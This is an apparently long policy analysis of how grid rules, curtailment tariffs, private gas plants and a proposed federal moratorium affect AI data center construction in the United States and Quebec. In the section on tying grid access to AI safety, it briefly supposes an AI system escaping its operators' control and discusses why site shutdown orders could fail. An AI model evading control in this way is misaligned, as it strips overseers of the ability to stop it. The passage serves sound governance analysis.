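Quebec had already begun to ration electricity for cryptocurrency mining. In 2018 miners, attracted by low prices, asked Hydro-Québec for thousands of megawatts. The province's energy regulator set aside 300 MW for them in 2019 and approved special terms. Hydro-Québec allocated only about 30 MW of this, and in 2022 it asked the regulator to suspend allocation of the rest because it expected to need the power for other customers.

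The special rate applies to "cryptographic use applied to blockchains". Customers pay it if they devote at least 50 kilowatts of installed capacity, enough to run about 15 modern mining machines, to mining or maintaining a cryptocurrency system for compensation. Most homes in Quebec heat with electricity, so the province is shortest of power on very cold mornings and evenings. Hydro-Québec may order these customers to cut their use to 5% of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year, which would allow cuts of six hours on each of 50 winter days.

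The formula from the Texas section gives the cost. A miner that normally runs at its peak loses 95% of its computing during the cuts:

300 × 0.95 ÷ 8,760 = 3.3% of a year's computing, or about 12 days.

For example, a 20 MW miner could keep 1 MW running and would lose 19 MW for up to 300 hours a year. That is at most 5,700 of the 175,200 megawatt-hours it would otherwise use, or about 3.3%, though Hydro-Québec may call for fewer hours in a mild winter. This maximum is about 40 times the average yearly loss of 0.08% estimated for a Texas data center without backup.

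A cryptocurrency miner can tolerate power cuts more easily than most computing businesses. Its machines make independent guesses, so it loses no unfinished work when it shuts them off, and it saves on electricity. It could also run generators during the cuts, but mining rarely earns enough to pay for diesel.

### How Hydro-Québec checks what the computers do

Hydro-Québec relies mainly on what customers declare. Anyone requesting a new or larger connection for blockchain computing must say so, and Hydro-Québec may refuse an incomplete or incorrect request. If a customer declares another purpose and Hydro-Québec discovers within five years of energizing the connection that the customer is mining, the customer must pay the connection costs that apply to miners. Miners typically replace their machines within about five years, so this period covers most of the working life of a dishonest customer's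 first machines.

Mining is also relatively easy to recognize. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do almost nothing else and run them at a steady rate day and night, so an inspector who saw the machines would know what they were for. General-purpose equipment is much harder to check. Until 2022 many people mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics processors, which can also train AI models, and the two uses look much the same from the outside. A declaration would then be only as reliable as the operator's records, and any attempt to apply such a rule to AI would have to solve this problem.

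The main US rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the computers do. Ohio's tariff, Senate Bill 6 and the federal orders apply to data centers or large customers of a certain size. Some US utilities do single out miners, as the Grant County district in Washington does with its minimum charge. Quebec's mining rate and its 300 hours of cuts currently do not apply to data centers that train AI models, so a miner that replaced its machines with AI chips could avoid both, as long as it told Hydro-Québec about the change.

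Quebec's limits on Bitcoin mining almost certainly did not reduce mining worldwide. The Bitcoin network pays out a fixed reward about every ten minutes, shared according to how much computing each miner contributes. When miners in one place shut down, the others earn more and have a reason to expand. Bitfarms, a company that started in Quebec, built large sites in Paraguay and Argentina.

China provided a much larger test when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by about half within weeks, then recovered by around the end of the year as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. AI companies would find it harder to move that fast, because an AI data center needs elaborate cooling and networking and takes years to build, while a mining site can be little more than a row of containers beside a substation.

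## Private power plants: how data centers avoid grid rules

A developer that can't get a grid connection soon enough can build a power plant beside the data center instead of moving abroad. This is called behind-the-meter generation because the power never passes through the utility's meter. Most of the rules in the earlier sections apply only to power from the grid, so a data center that makes its own power can avoid many of them. Natural gas fuels about 80% of these private supplies, according to S&P Global.

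Developers build private power plants mainly to open their data centers sooner. Connecting a data center to the grid can take seven years in parts of Virginia, according to Michael Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from the research firm Cleanview. Stricter grid rules add to the incentive. Bracewell (2026) concluded that under Senate Bill 6, the risk of being cut off in an emergency gives Texas developers another reason to generate their own power. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge also encourages developers to do so.

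### How independent a site can be

Almost every large data center buys grid power and has backup generators, usually diesel. Others run their own plants every day. The table shows how far the grid rules apply to each arrangement.

| How the site gets power | Tariff | Curtailment orders | Connection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, with backup generators | On all its demand | Apply, but the site can switch to its generators | Apply in full |
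| Its own plant and a smaller grid connection | On the capacity it reserves | Apply only to its grid power | Apply to the smaller connection |
| Its own plant until the grid connection is ready | None at first | None at first | The site waits in the queue while it runs |
| Its own plant and no grid connection ("islanded") | None | None | None |

If a 500 MW data center in AEP Ohio's territory builds a 300 MW gas plant and reserves only 200 MW from the grid, its minimum transmission charge falls from about $2.9 million a month to $1.1 million. But it needs spare generators, because it can't draw more than 200 MW from the grid if its plant breaks down.

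Texas has an established legal form for private power supply, the private use network. Mondaq describes it as a network that connects to the ERCOT grid at a single point and serves only its owner's demand, typically using the grid for backup. The toughest terms in Senate Bill 6 cover only data centers that share a meter with an older power plant, so a developer that builds a new plant avoids those terms.

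Some companies build a private plant to use until the grid connection arrives. Meta is installing 813 small gas generators, totaling 366 MW, at its data center in El Paso. They will operate without a grid connection for five years, after which the local utility will probably ask to connect them. A regulator will have much less leverage by then, since refusing would leave Meta with more expensive power but would not shut down the data center.

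A data center with its own power plants and no grid connection avoids the utility altogether. In New Albany, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants for Meta that won't connect to the grid. AEP Ohio has told new customers in that region to expect to wait until about 2031. Its tariff doesn't affect the plants because they reserve none of the utility's capacity.

### Abilene, Memphis and Shackelford County

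The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI, uses both its own gas turbines and the grid. Crusoe ordered 10 turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, nearly 1 GW in total, though some may go to other sites. In January 2026 it finished installing the first 10 turbines at Abilene, with a capacity of 360 MW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the campus was to start on its own gas power and then connect to the grid to expand. The buildings that Oracle had taken over by September 2026 can use 618 MW, so the first turbines could supply less than 60% of that. Once the grid connection is large and reliable enough, Crusoe can keep the turbines as backup.

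xAI, the AI company that SpaceX now owns, moved faster. It brought trailer-mounted gas generators to Memphis in June 2024 and had the first chips of its Colossus 1 data center running by early September. Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid. For Colossus 2, xAI put its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It started with 18 turbines in August 2025, had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). By the middle of 2026 the two sites had 1,498 MW of turbines, about three-quarters of all the private data center power running in the United States.

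None of the 69 turbines had an air permit. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that xAI didn't need one as long as the turbines stayed on trailers and ran for less than a year. When the year was nearly up, xAI asked for more time because its suppliers were late with 41 permanent turbines, totaling 1.2 GW. On July 30 the agency let 13 of the temporary ones run past the deadline, three of them by up to five months. The last of the 69 must stop by July 14, 2027. The state has granted a permit for the permanent turbines, but the NAACP and two other groups have appealed that decision.

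The NAACP also sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules and let the case continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The Justice Department had tried to end the suit, arguing that it threatened national security because the military uses xAI's models, but Brown found that concern irrelevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On November 30 the government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026). Brown had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. Even if xAI loses, it will have powered its computing with unpermitted turbines for more than a year.

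Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, is much larger. In November 2026 Texas gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW to supply it. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Vantage first announced Frontier as a 1.4 GW campus, according to Latitude Media, so either the campus has grown or many of the engines are spares. Workers had put up the frames of several buildings by the spring, but Thomas expects most of the power to arrive no earlier than 2027.

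A permit does not guarantee that anyone will build the plant. Fermi America has permission for a private grid near Amarillo, called Project Matador, with plans for up to 17 GW. Satellite images showed little construction there for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Fermi had not signed a tenant and couldn't raise the money without one.

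### How much planned capacity will make its own power

Thomas counted 59 US data centers that planned to generate their own power, with about 90 GW of plants between them. That was more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Developers had announced 92% of it since the beginning of 2025.

| Status of the power plant, mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
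| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

The 2 GW in operation is about 3% of the grid power that US data centers had at the end of 2025. Estimates of what is under construction vary widely. S&P Global counts 55 GW of North American projects in the initial stages of construction, which must include work at a much earlier stage than Thomas counts.

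Cleanview's total of announced capacity had reached 97 GW by August, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). By October, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants with over 115 GW of capacity, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). In Texas, data centers now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, and Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW before Governor-elect Hinojosa takes office in January.

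Most of these developers still want to connect to the grid eventually. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, which tracks only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 GW, that will rely mainly on their own power. S&P Global expects private plants to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030 and most sites to move to the grid later. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects private plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

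### Twice the price, and often worth it

Private power costs about 16 to 17 cents per kWh, including spare equipment and the local network, according to S&P Global. That is at least twice what large customers typically pay a utility. Rabobank finds a smaller gap, with private power at 10 to 16.5 cents and grid power at 9 to 9.5 cents.

Electricity for a 1 GW site running all year would cost $1.45 billion at 16.5 cents per kWh, compared with $0.7 billion at 8 cents. The difference of about $750 million would add 7% to the site's total yearly cost, based on the Ohio section's figures, and would come to $3.7 billion over five years. Idle equipment costs the developer about $830 million a month, so private power pays for itself over that period if it opens the site four and a half months sooner.

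That calculation assumes the company has already bought the chips. A company that can postpone buying them loses less by waiting, but it still gives up revenue, which Thomas puts at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* estimates that the extra cost of private power is only 2% to 6% of what AI data centers earn.

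### Turbine delivery times

Getting equipment is a bigger obstacle than price. The large, efficient gas turbines that utilities buy have a US waiting list of roughly six years, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. Only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use them. Other developers are buying smaller machines that arrive sooner but often burn more fuel. Rabobank gives delivery times of 90 days for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, and three to seven years for heavy turbines.

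GE Vernova advertises that it can install a 35 MW trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days, but the buyer has to obtain one first. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines, totaling 1.21 GW, from Boom Supersonic for $1.25 billion, with the first deliveries due in 2027. Boom is developing a passenger jet and has never sold a power plant. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells, makes about 1 GW a year and hopes to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Oracle wants 2.45 GW of fuel cells for a single campus.

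Buyers also pay to take over other companies' places in line for generators. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly spent about $3.4 billion on orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators (Cybernews, *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*, 2026). The seller, OnePwr, a Texas company, had placed the orders two years earlier and apparently couldn't finance them. Anthropic should receive the generators within two years. At $2 million per megawatt, they cost about 4% of what it costs to build and equip an AI data center of the same size.

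### If the grid became harder to join

Thomas expects private plants to supply about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, an increase of 2 to 10 GW in 2027. The top of that range matches BloombergNEF's estimate of the most data center demand the US grid has ever connected in a year.

But developers planned these plants before any new restriction. If regulators froze grid connections in January, the developers they turned away would be ordering equipment from factories that are already behind on orders, so private power would replace little of the lost capacity in the first year.

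Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for private power equipment. If manufacturers delivered all of it over five years and a third of the machines were spares, private plants would add 10 GW of usable power a year, as much as the grid added in its best year. My guess is that a national freeze on grid connections would hold data centers back most in its first two years and much less by the fourth. During a freeze, sites that had planned to move to the grid would also keep running their own plants, making turbines harder for everyone else to get.

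Reliability problems may slow this growth. Crusoe's Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. In July 2026 an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. Training can resume from a saved copy after an interruption, but customers notice when a chatbot stops. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that private plants are a "flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that developers won't build much of what they have announced.

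Lenders may be cautious as well. S&P recently cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of its data center spending, which includes private power. Shah may be right about the total, but 2 GW is already running, and companies that have paid for equipment have a strong reason to use it.

### Rules that apply to private plants

A private plant still needs permission from several public bodies. None of the rules below is meant to slow AI, and some states have recently loosened theirs to attract data centers.

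| Rule | Who controls it | Which sites it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits | State environmental agencies, under federal law | Nearly all gas-fired sites |
| Gas pipelines | FERC for interstate lines, states for most others, and whoever owns the land | All gas-fired sites, least those near gas fields |
| State law on private power supply | Legislatures and utility commissions | Any private plant in the state |
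| PJM's limit on netting | PJM, with FERC's approval | Sites in PJM with both a private plant and a grid connection |

Air permits are the most immediate obstacle. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW gas plant at its Vineland data center. Microsoft has agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion for computing capacity there, to be delivered in nine installments, seven of which depend on the plant. The Texas permit halt delayed other private gas plants by about two months.

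An environmental agency generally has to approve a power plant that meets the pollution limits, so it can delay a clean plant but can't refuse it because of how the computers it powers are used. Developers can also choose cleaner equipment, as Oracle did for Project Jupiter, its planned campus in New Mexico. Partly because of local opposition, Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells in its plans, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. Mississippi's agency had authority over xAI's turbines, on Brown's reading of the rules, but chose not to use it.

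Fuel cells still need gas, and New Mexico's top land official then rejected the pipeline that would have supplied Project Jupiter, which could delay the campus by years. Elsewhere, developers have more choice of route and supplier. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, whose article Mondaq summarizes, describe the interstate pipeline system as highly competitive. Several of the largest projects are in West Texas or Pennsylvania, close to major gas fields, where a developer needs only a short line. FERC, which approves interstate lines, also aims to speed up the supply of power for AI.

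State legislatures have the broadest power over private plants. They could require every plant above a certain size to get approval from a utility commission, or forbid plant owners to sell power to a data center next door. Texas already limits private use networks to serving their owner's demand, which could complicate projects where one company owns the plant and another owns the servers.

Recent state laws have loosened the rules for private power plants. In 2025 Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public notice or hearing, and New Mexico exempted private networks from its renewable energy requirements. Wyoming has an 18-month review for large industrial sites, but some developers avoid it by building in existing industrial parks. A state that tightened its law alone would probably lose projects to its neighbors, as with curtailment rules in PJM.

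### PJM's 50 MW limit

PJM's limit deals with the narrower problem that a data center with its own plant can use the grid as free backup. Utilities in PJM pay for the transmission system according to their customers' peak demand. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*, the existing rules let a utility first subtract, or "net", the power that customers generate on site. A 500 MW data center with a 450 MW plant therefore counts as 50 MW, even though it may need all 500 MW from the grid if the plant fails.

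In December 2025 FERC found that netting by large customers unfairly shifts costs to everyone else. It also worried that the grid might not have enough power when on-site plants failed (Willkie, 2026). FERC found PJM's proposed 50 MW threshold reasonable. But it rejected PJM's plan to measure the threshold by the combined rating of a customer's generators (Blank Rome, 2026) and required PJM to use the customer's demand instead (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). A 40 MW factory with 60 MW of generators, including spares, would have exceeded the limit under PJM's method but doesn't under FERC's.

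PJM's November 2026 filing would let a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its demand, so the 500 MW data center would count as 450 MW. If its utility charged for the extra 400 MW at AEP Ohio's transmission rate, the site would owe another $32 million a year, or about 0.6% of its yearly cost. FERC has opened PJM's new services to customers with on-site plants, so the site could avoid most of that charge by reserving 50 MW of firm service and agreeing never to draw more. It would then have to provide its own backup.

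Holland & Knight lists exemptions for existing contracts, customers in transition and some cogeneration plants, which produce useful heat as well as electricity. National Law Review explains that the cogeneration exemption covers plants so closely tied to a factory that the factory shuts down when the generator does, so the factory never needs replacement power from the grid.

FERC could approve a stricter limit on netting if PJM proposed and justified one. The Southwest Power Pool already allows none. Even a limit of zero would not affect Meta's plants in New Albany, which are inside PJM's territory but have no grid connection to charge for.

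## Proposals to tie grid access to AI safety

Two proposals, unlike the rules described so far, are motivated by the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want to stop construction of AI data centers until Congress regulates AI. Some AI safety advocates would let construction continue but use the grid connection process to find out what the computers do and to keep a way of interrupting them. Neither proposal is in force.

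### The moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the Senate bill on March 25, 2026. One of its declared purposes is to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The bill's findings cite an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

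The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers. Work on half-built sites would have to stop, but finished ones could keep running. Because the ban applies to construction, a developer could not avoid it by building a gas plant and staying off the grid.

A site of any size would count as an AI data center if it developed or ran AI models "at scale". A site above 20 MW would also count if it could deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or if it cooled its hardware with liquid. An ordinary rack (a cabinet of servers) often draws less than 10 kilowatts, while one full of Nvidia's recent AI chips draws more than 100. Adjoining sites under common control would count as one site.

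The bill doesn't define "at scale" or "upgrading", and the second omission matters more. The definition of a data center includes server racks, so the government might treat replacing old chips with new ones as an upgrade. Existing sites could then add computing only through better software. Otherwise, a 100 MW site could double its computing by installing chips that do twice as much work per watt.

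The moratorium would end only when Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met these conditions:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten people's health, their rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Nearby communities can reject them, and the jobs they create are union jobs.

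Only the first condition deals with dangerous models. Congress could pass a strict AI licensing law and still not meet the conditions for lifting the moratorium because it had not settled the labor rules. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary vote without meeting them. The conditions would mainly change what happens when Congress does nothing. Companies can now keep building if Congress fails to regulate AI, but the bill would stop them, which would give them a reason to lobby for an AI law instead of against one.

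The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all the conditions, so the ban would cover almost the whole world at first. It would not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, energy and water use, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. The bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium, but the secretary could make future permits depend on compliance.

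Neither chamber has voted on the bill, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action on it beyond referral to committees. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors. The summary in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentions threats to "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate text mentions the future of humanity.

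Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. On November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One of them, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone also supports a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He is the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that received the House bill.

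President Trump wants more data centers and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The bill is therefore unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Using the connection process to learn what a site does

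The second proposal would add AI safety conditions to the steps a large data center already goes through to get power.

| Stage | What the operator would have to do | Existing practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Disclose the owner, the main customers and whether the site will train or run the most capable models | Quebec's declarations by cryptocurrency miners |
| Before energization | Prove those statements, the site's security and its shutdown procedures | Utilities wait for an electrical inspector's approval before connecting a building |
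| Service contract | Accept a smaller, slower or non-firm connection if it fails to comply | Ireland requires large data centers to bring new power supply |
| Operation | Report new kinds of model, major customers and large chip upgrades | The European Union requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use |
| Emergency | Stop specified computing when the government orders it | Load shedding |

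A separate AI safety or cybersecurity agency, rather than the utility, would judge whether a model was safe and tell the utility the result. If a developer asked for 1 GW to train AI models, the agency might approve the full connection once auditors had confirmed who could use the chips and how staff would shut them down. If the developer refused the audit, the utility might offer 200 MW of non-firm service until the developer agreed.

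The proposal's supporters want to avoid delaying ordinary data centers, so they favor standard forms, confidential reports and quick approval for companies that comply. The government would then know in advance where the most capable models run, since it might have only hours to act in a crisis. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would still need electricity, cooling and people to maintain its machines, and switches outside its software might be harder for it to defeat.

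Supporters admit that tying grid access to AI safety has serious weaknesses. Energy regulators may lack the authority and staff to do this, and industry could weaken the rules until they had little effect. Companies could move abroad, generate their own power, spread the work over several sites or describe AI work as ordinary cloud computing. A shutdown could also cut off a hospital or bank that uses the same building. A government could misuse customer records for surveillance or censorship. The rules would not affect a dangerous model that ran on a small number of computers.

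Emergency interruption looks like the weakest part of the plan. As in the Texas example, a data center with enough generators can disconnect from the grid and keep computing, so a shutdown order would have to cover the generators too. Even shutting down the whole site would not affect a copy of the model running elsewhere.

Verification would be difficult because AI chips look the same whatever they are computing, a problem Quebec mostly avoids with Bitcoin miners. Someone with AI expertise would have to check the operator's records.

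Disclosure is much more practical. PJM's registry already covers customers of 50 MW or more, and adding a question about AI training would take little work. The new flexible services also give operators a reason to explain what they run, because operators have to work out which jobs can stop at short notice.

### What a pause could achieve

Critics of the moratorium argue that companies would build abroad. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the Interior Secretary that the moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. In the Asterisk article on the bill, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, points to the Middle East, where data center capacity may grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years.

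That is less than 3% of the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects in the United States in 2030, and new sites abroad would take years to build. A US halt would probably slow growth worldwide at first, but the effect would shrink as other countries caught up. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez included the export ban to prevent this. Purser replies that the ban would use up America's influence over the chip supply on labor and environmental demands unrelated to AI safety, and would push other countries to make their own chips. The ban would be easier to defend if it required only safety laws.

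The same worry is also a reason for a national rule within the United States. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* notes that developers respond to local bans by moving to nearby places with weaker protections. In one case, a project moved from Memphis across the state line.

Purser's second objection is that regulating buildings is a poor way to target dangerous models. About a quarter of data center workloads in 2025 were AI, and the 20-kilowatt test would also catch ordinary cloud computing sites. AI would also keep improving during a halt through better algorithms and tools for AI agents. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay by a writer who wants a treaty against superintelligence, predicts that a year-long freeze might delay the most capable AI by only months, because existing data centers would keep running.

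The case for regulating data centers is that they are large, slow to build and hard to hide, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it in minutes. A rule aimed at sites of several hundred megawatts would cover the largest training runs and leave most other computing alone, but the bill's 20 MW threshold is far too low for that. The treaty favored in the essay would also depend on monitoring data centers, so the disclosure rules in the second proposal could help enforce it.

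A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* objects that AI companies would pay more to build. This is a good argument against using tariffs to slow AI, as the Ohio figures showed, but it doesn't apply to a ban.

Purser also asks what Congress would do with the extra time, and suggests a stronger AI safety institute with mandatory tests, better protection for whistleblowers and chip export controls without the bill's other conditions. Congress could pass all of these without a moratorium. Similarly, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that local and state pauses, including New York's, will achieve little unless officials use them to collect data and work with residents and industry. New York's pause stops state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year.

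The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't be catastrophic, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. But a moratorium doesn't guarantee that anyone does the research. The Senate bill requires government review of AI products, yet it doesn't fund safety work or specify what reviewers must test.

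A pause could even leave the world less prepared. One reader of the essay on Sanders's plan worried that lagging developers would catch up, and that capability would jump when new computing capacity arrived. That risk depends on how much algorithms improve during the pause and how quickly construction resumes afterwards. Limiting the rate of construction after the moratorium would reduce the risk, but the Senate bill has no such limit.

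### Allies who care mainly about bills

The essay on Sanders's plan also warned that AI safety could become a left-wing cause, making later regulation harder to pass. The writer feared a repeat of the backlash that pushed part of the technology industry to the right in 2024.

Events since then have weakened this objection. In November 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, has said he would support local moratoriums. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that data center restrictions were on the ballot in 40 places across 10 states that month and passed in almost all of them. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed new data centers in their communities.

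Those voters may have little interest in AI safety. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress for a moratorium. Their reasons, according to Common Dreams' *230+ Environmental Groups Call On Congress to Impose Moratorium*, were electricity and water use, climate change, household bills and lost jobs.

AI safety advocates have a practical reason to work with local groups that oppose data centers. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that about 200 people attended the largest AI safety protest in US history, in San Francisco in March 2026. Hundreds had come to a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000, and the developer later withdrew. Local opposition preceded the cancellation of more than 25 US projects in 2025.

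The alliance is awkward for both sides. The labor writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of human extinction had alienated some people on the labor left. Some safety advocates think that local campaigns exaggerate how much water data centers use. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that moratoriums won't give the public control over how AI develops. A reader of Purser's article was more hopeful, suggesting that because the bill addresses other people's worries, it might get them to listen to warnings about AI that they would otherwise ignore.

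A bigger problem is that Congress can satisfy people worried about their bills without slowing AI. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking state commissions to consider charging large data centers the full cost of grid upgrades (Broadband Breakfast, *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality*, 2026). Senate Democrats later blocked it. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill that would make data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades (Greenwood, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, 2026). That bill would also speed up federal approval of energy projects, which would help data centers get power sooner.

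Protecting household electricity bills can also undermine the use of grid access to control AI. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring data centers to have their own power source. That would keep the data centers' power costs off household bills, but it would also remove the sites from the oversight of the utilities and commissions that the second proposal relies on. The two groups would need to agree on rules for private power plants before jointly supporting such a bill.

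### Could regulators act without a new law?

*NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) would keep FERC from limiting service because an AI model was dangerous, though it lets FERC stop companies from passing some costs on to customers. The NAACP had asked FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the agency had no such power but could stop companies from charging customers for the costs of illegal discrimination.

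By the same reasoning, FERC could probably ask whether a site will train AI, because thousands of chips working in step can make demand rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds. A 2005 law gave it authority over the high-voltage grid's cybersecurity, so it could also approve security standards for equipment that a hacker might use to disrupt that grid. It could not ask whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

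Courts would probably be skeptical of a more creative reading. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. A FERC rule that held back the AI industry on safety grounds would be easy to challenge on that basis.

State commissions work under 50 different sets of laws, many of which mention the public interest. Courts generally read such phrases in light of a commission's job of securing reliable service at fair rates. A cryptocurrency case shows how much discretion this leaves. The Grant County utility in Washington, a public body that sets its own rates, put miners in a separate rate class, citing the risk that their business would collapse and leave other customers with the costs. Miners sued for discrimination and lost in *Blocktree Properties v. Public Utility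 District No. 2 of Grant County* (2020), and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year.

The Ohio commission gave a similar reason for its data center tariff. Neither decision supports treating two otherwise identical 500 MW sites differently because one trains AI and the other stores photographs.

Commissioners who are worried about AI might still vote for strict rules that have a good grid justification. A 1983 Supreme Court case, *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, gives them some support. California had stopped approving nuclear plants until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste, a conditional pause much like the one Sanders proposes. Federal law left radiation safety to federal regulators, but the Court upheld the pause because California had given an economic reason for it, and declined to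 investigate the legislators' real motives.

However, that case was about a state law, and commissions usually have to support their decisions with evidence. A commission could cut off data centers during a shortage, but it would have no lawful reason to continue once there was enough power, even if its members were worried about AI. A condition such as an independent audit of a model would fail from the start, because the audit doesn't affect the cost or reliability of power.

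Legislatures have much more freedom. In 2022 New York's legislature imposed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power cryptocurrency mining. British Columbia's cabinet suspended new connections for miners for 18 months, using its power to direct the province's utility regulator. A court upheld the suspension in *Conifex Timber v. British Columbia* (2024). Both governments singled out a type of computing, as Quebec does. Legislatures can also protect miners, as Montana did in 2023 by prohibiting discriminatory electricity rates for them.

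A state legislature could order its utility commission to require an AI safety certificate before a large data center connects. AI safety, unlike nuclear safety, is not yet reserved to the federal government. However, in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The state would also have to keep the requirement out of the grid operator's transmission studies, because FERC claims sole authority over those, but it could attach the requirement to retail service or a building permit.

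Congress could impose a moratorium or a national certificate itself. Owners of half-built data centers would probably demand compensation, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. The Sanders bill has no end date and would stop projects already under construction, so data center owners would have a stronger claim than the Lake Tahoe landowners did.

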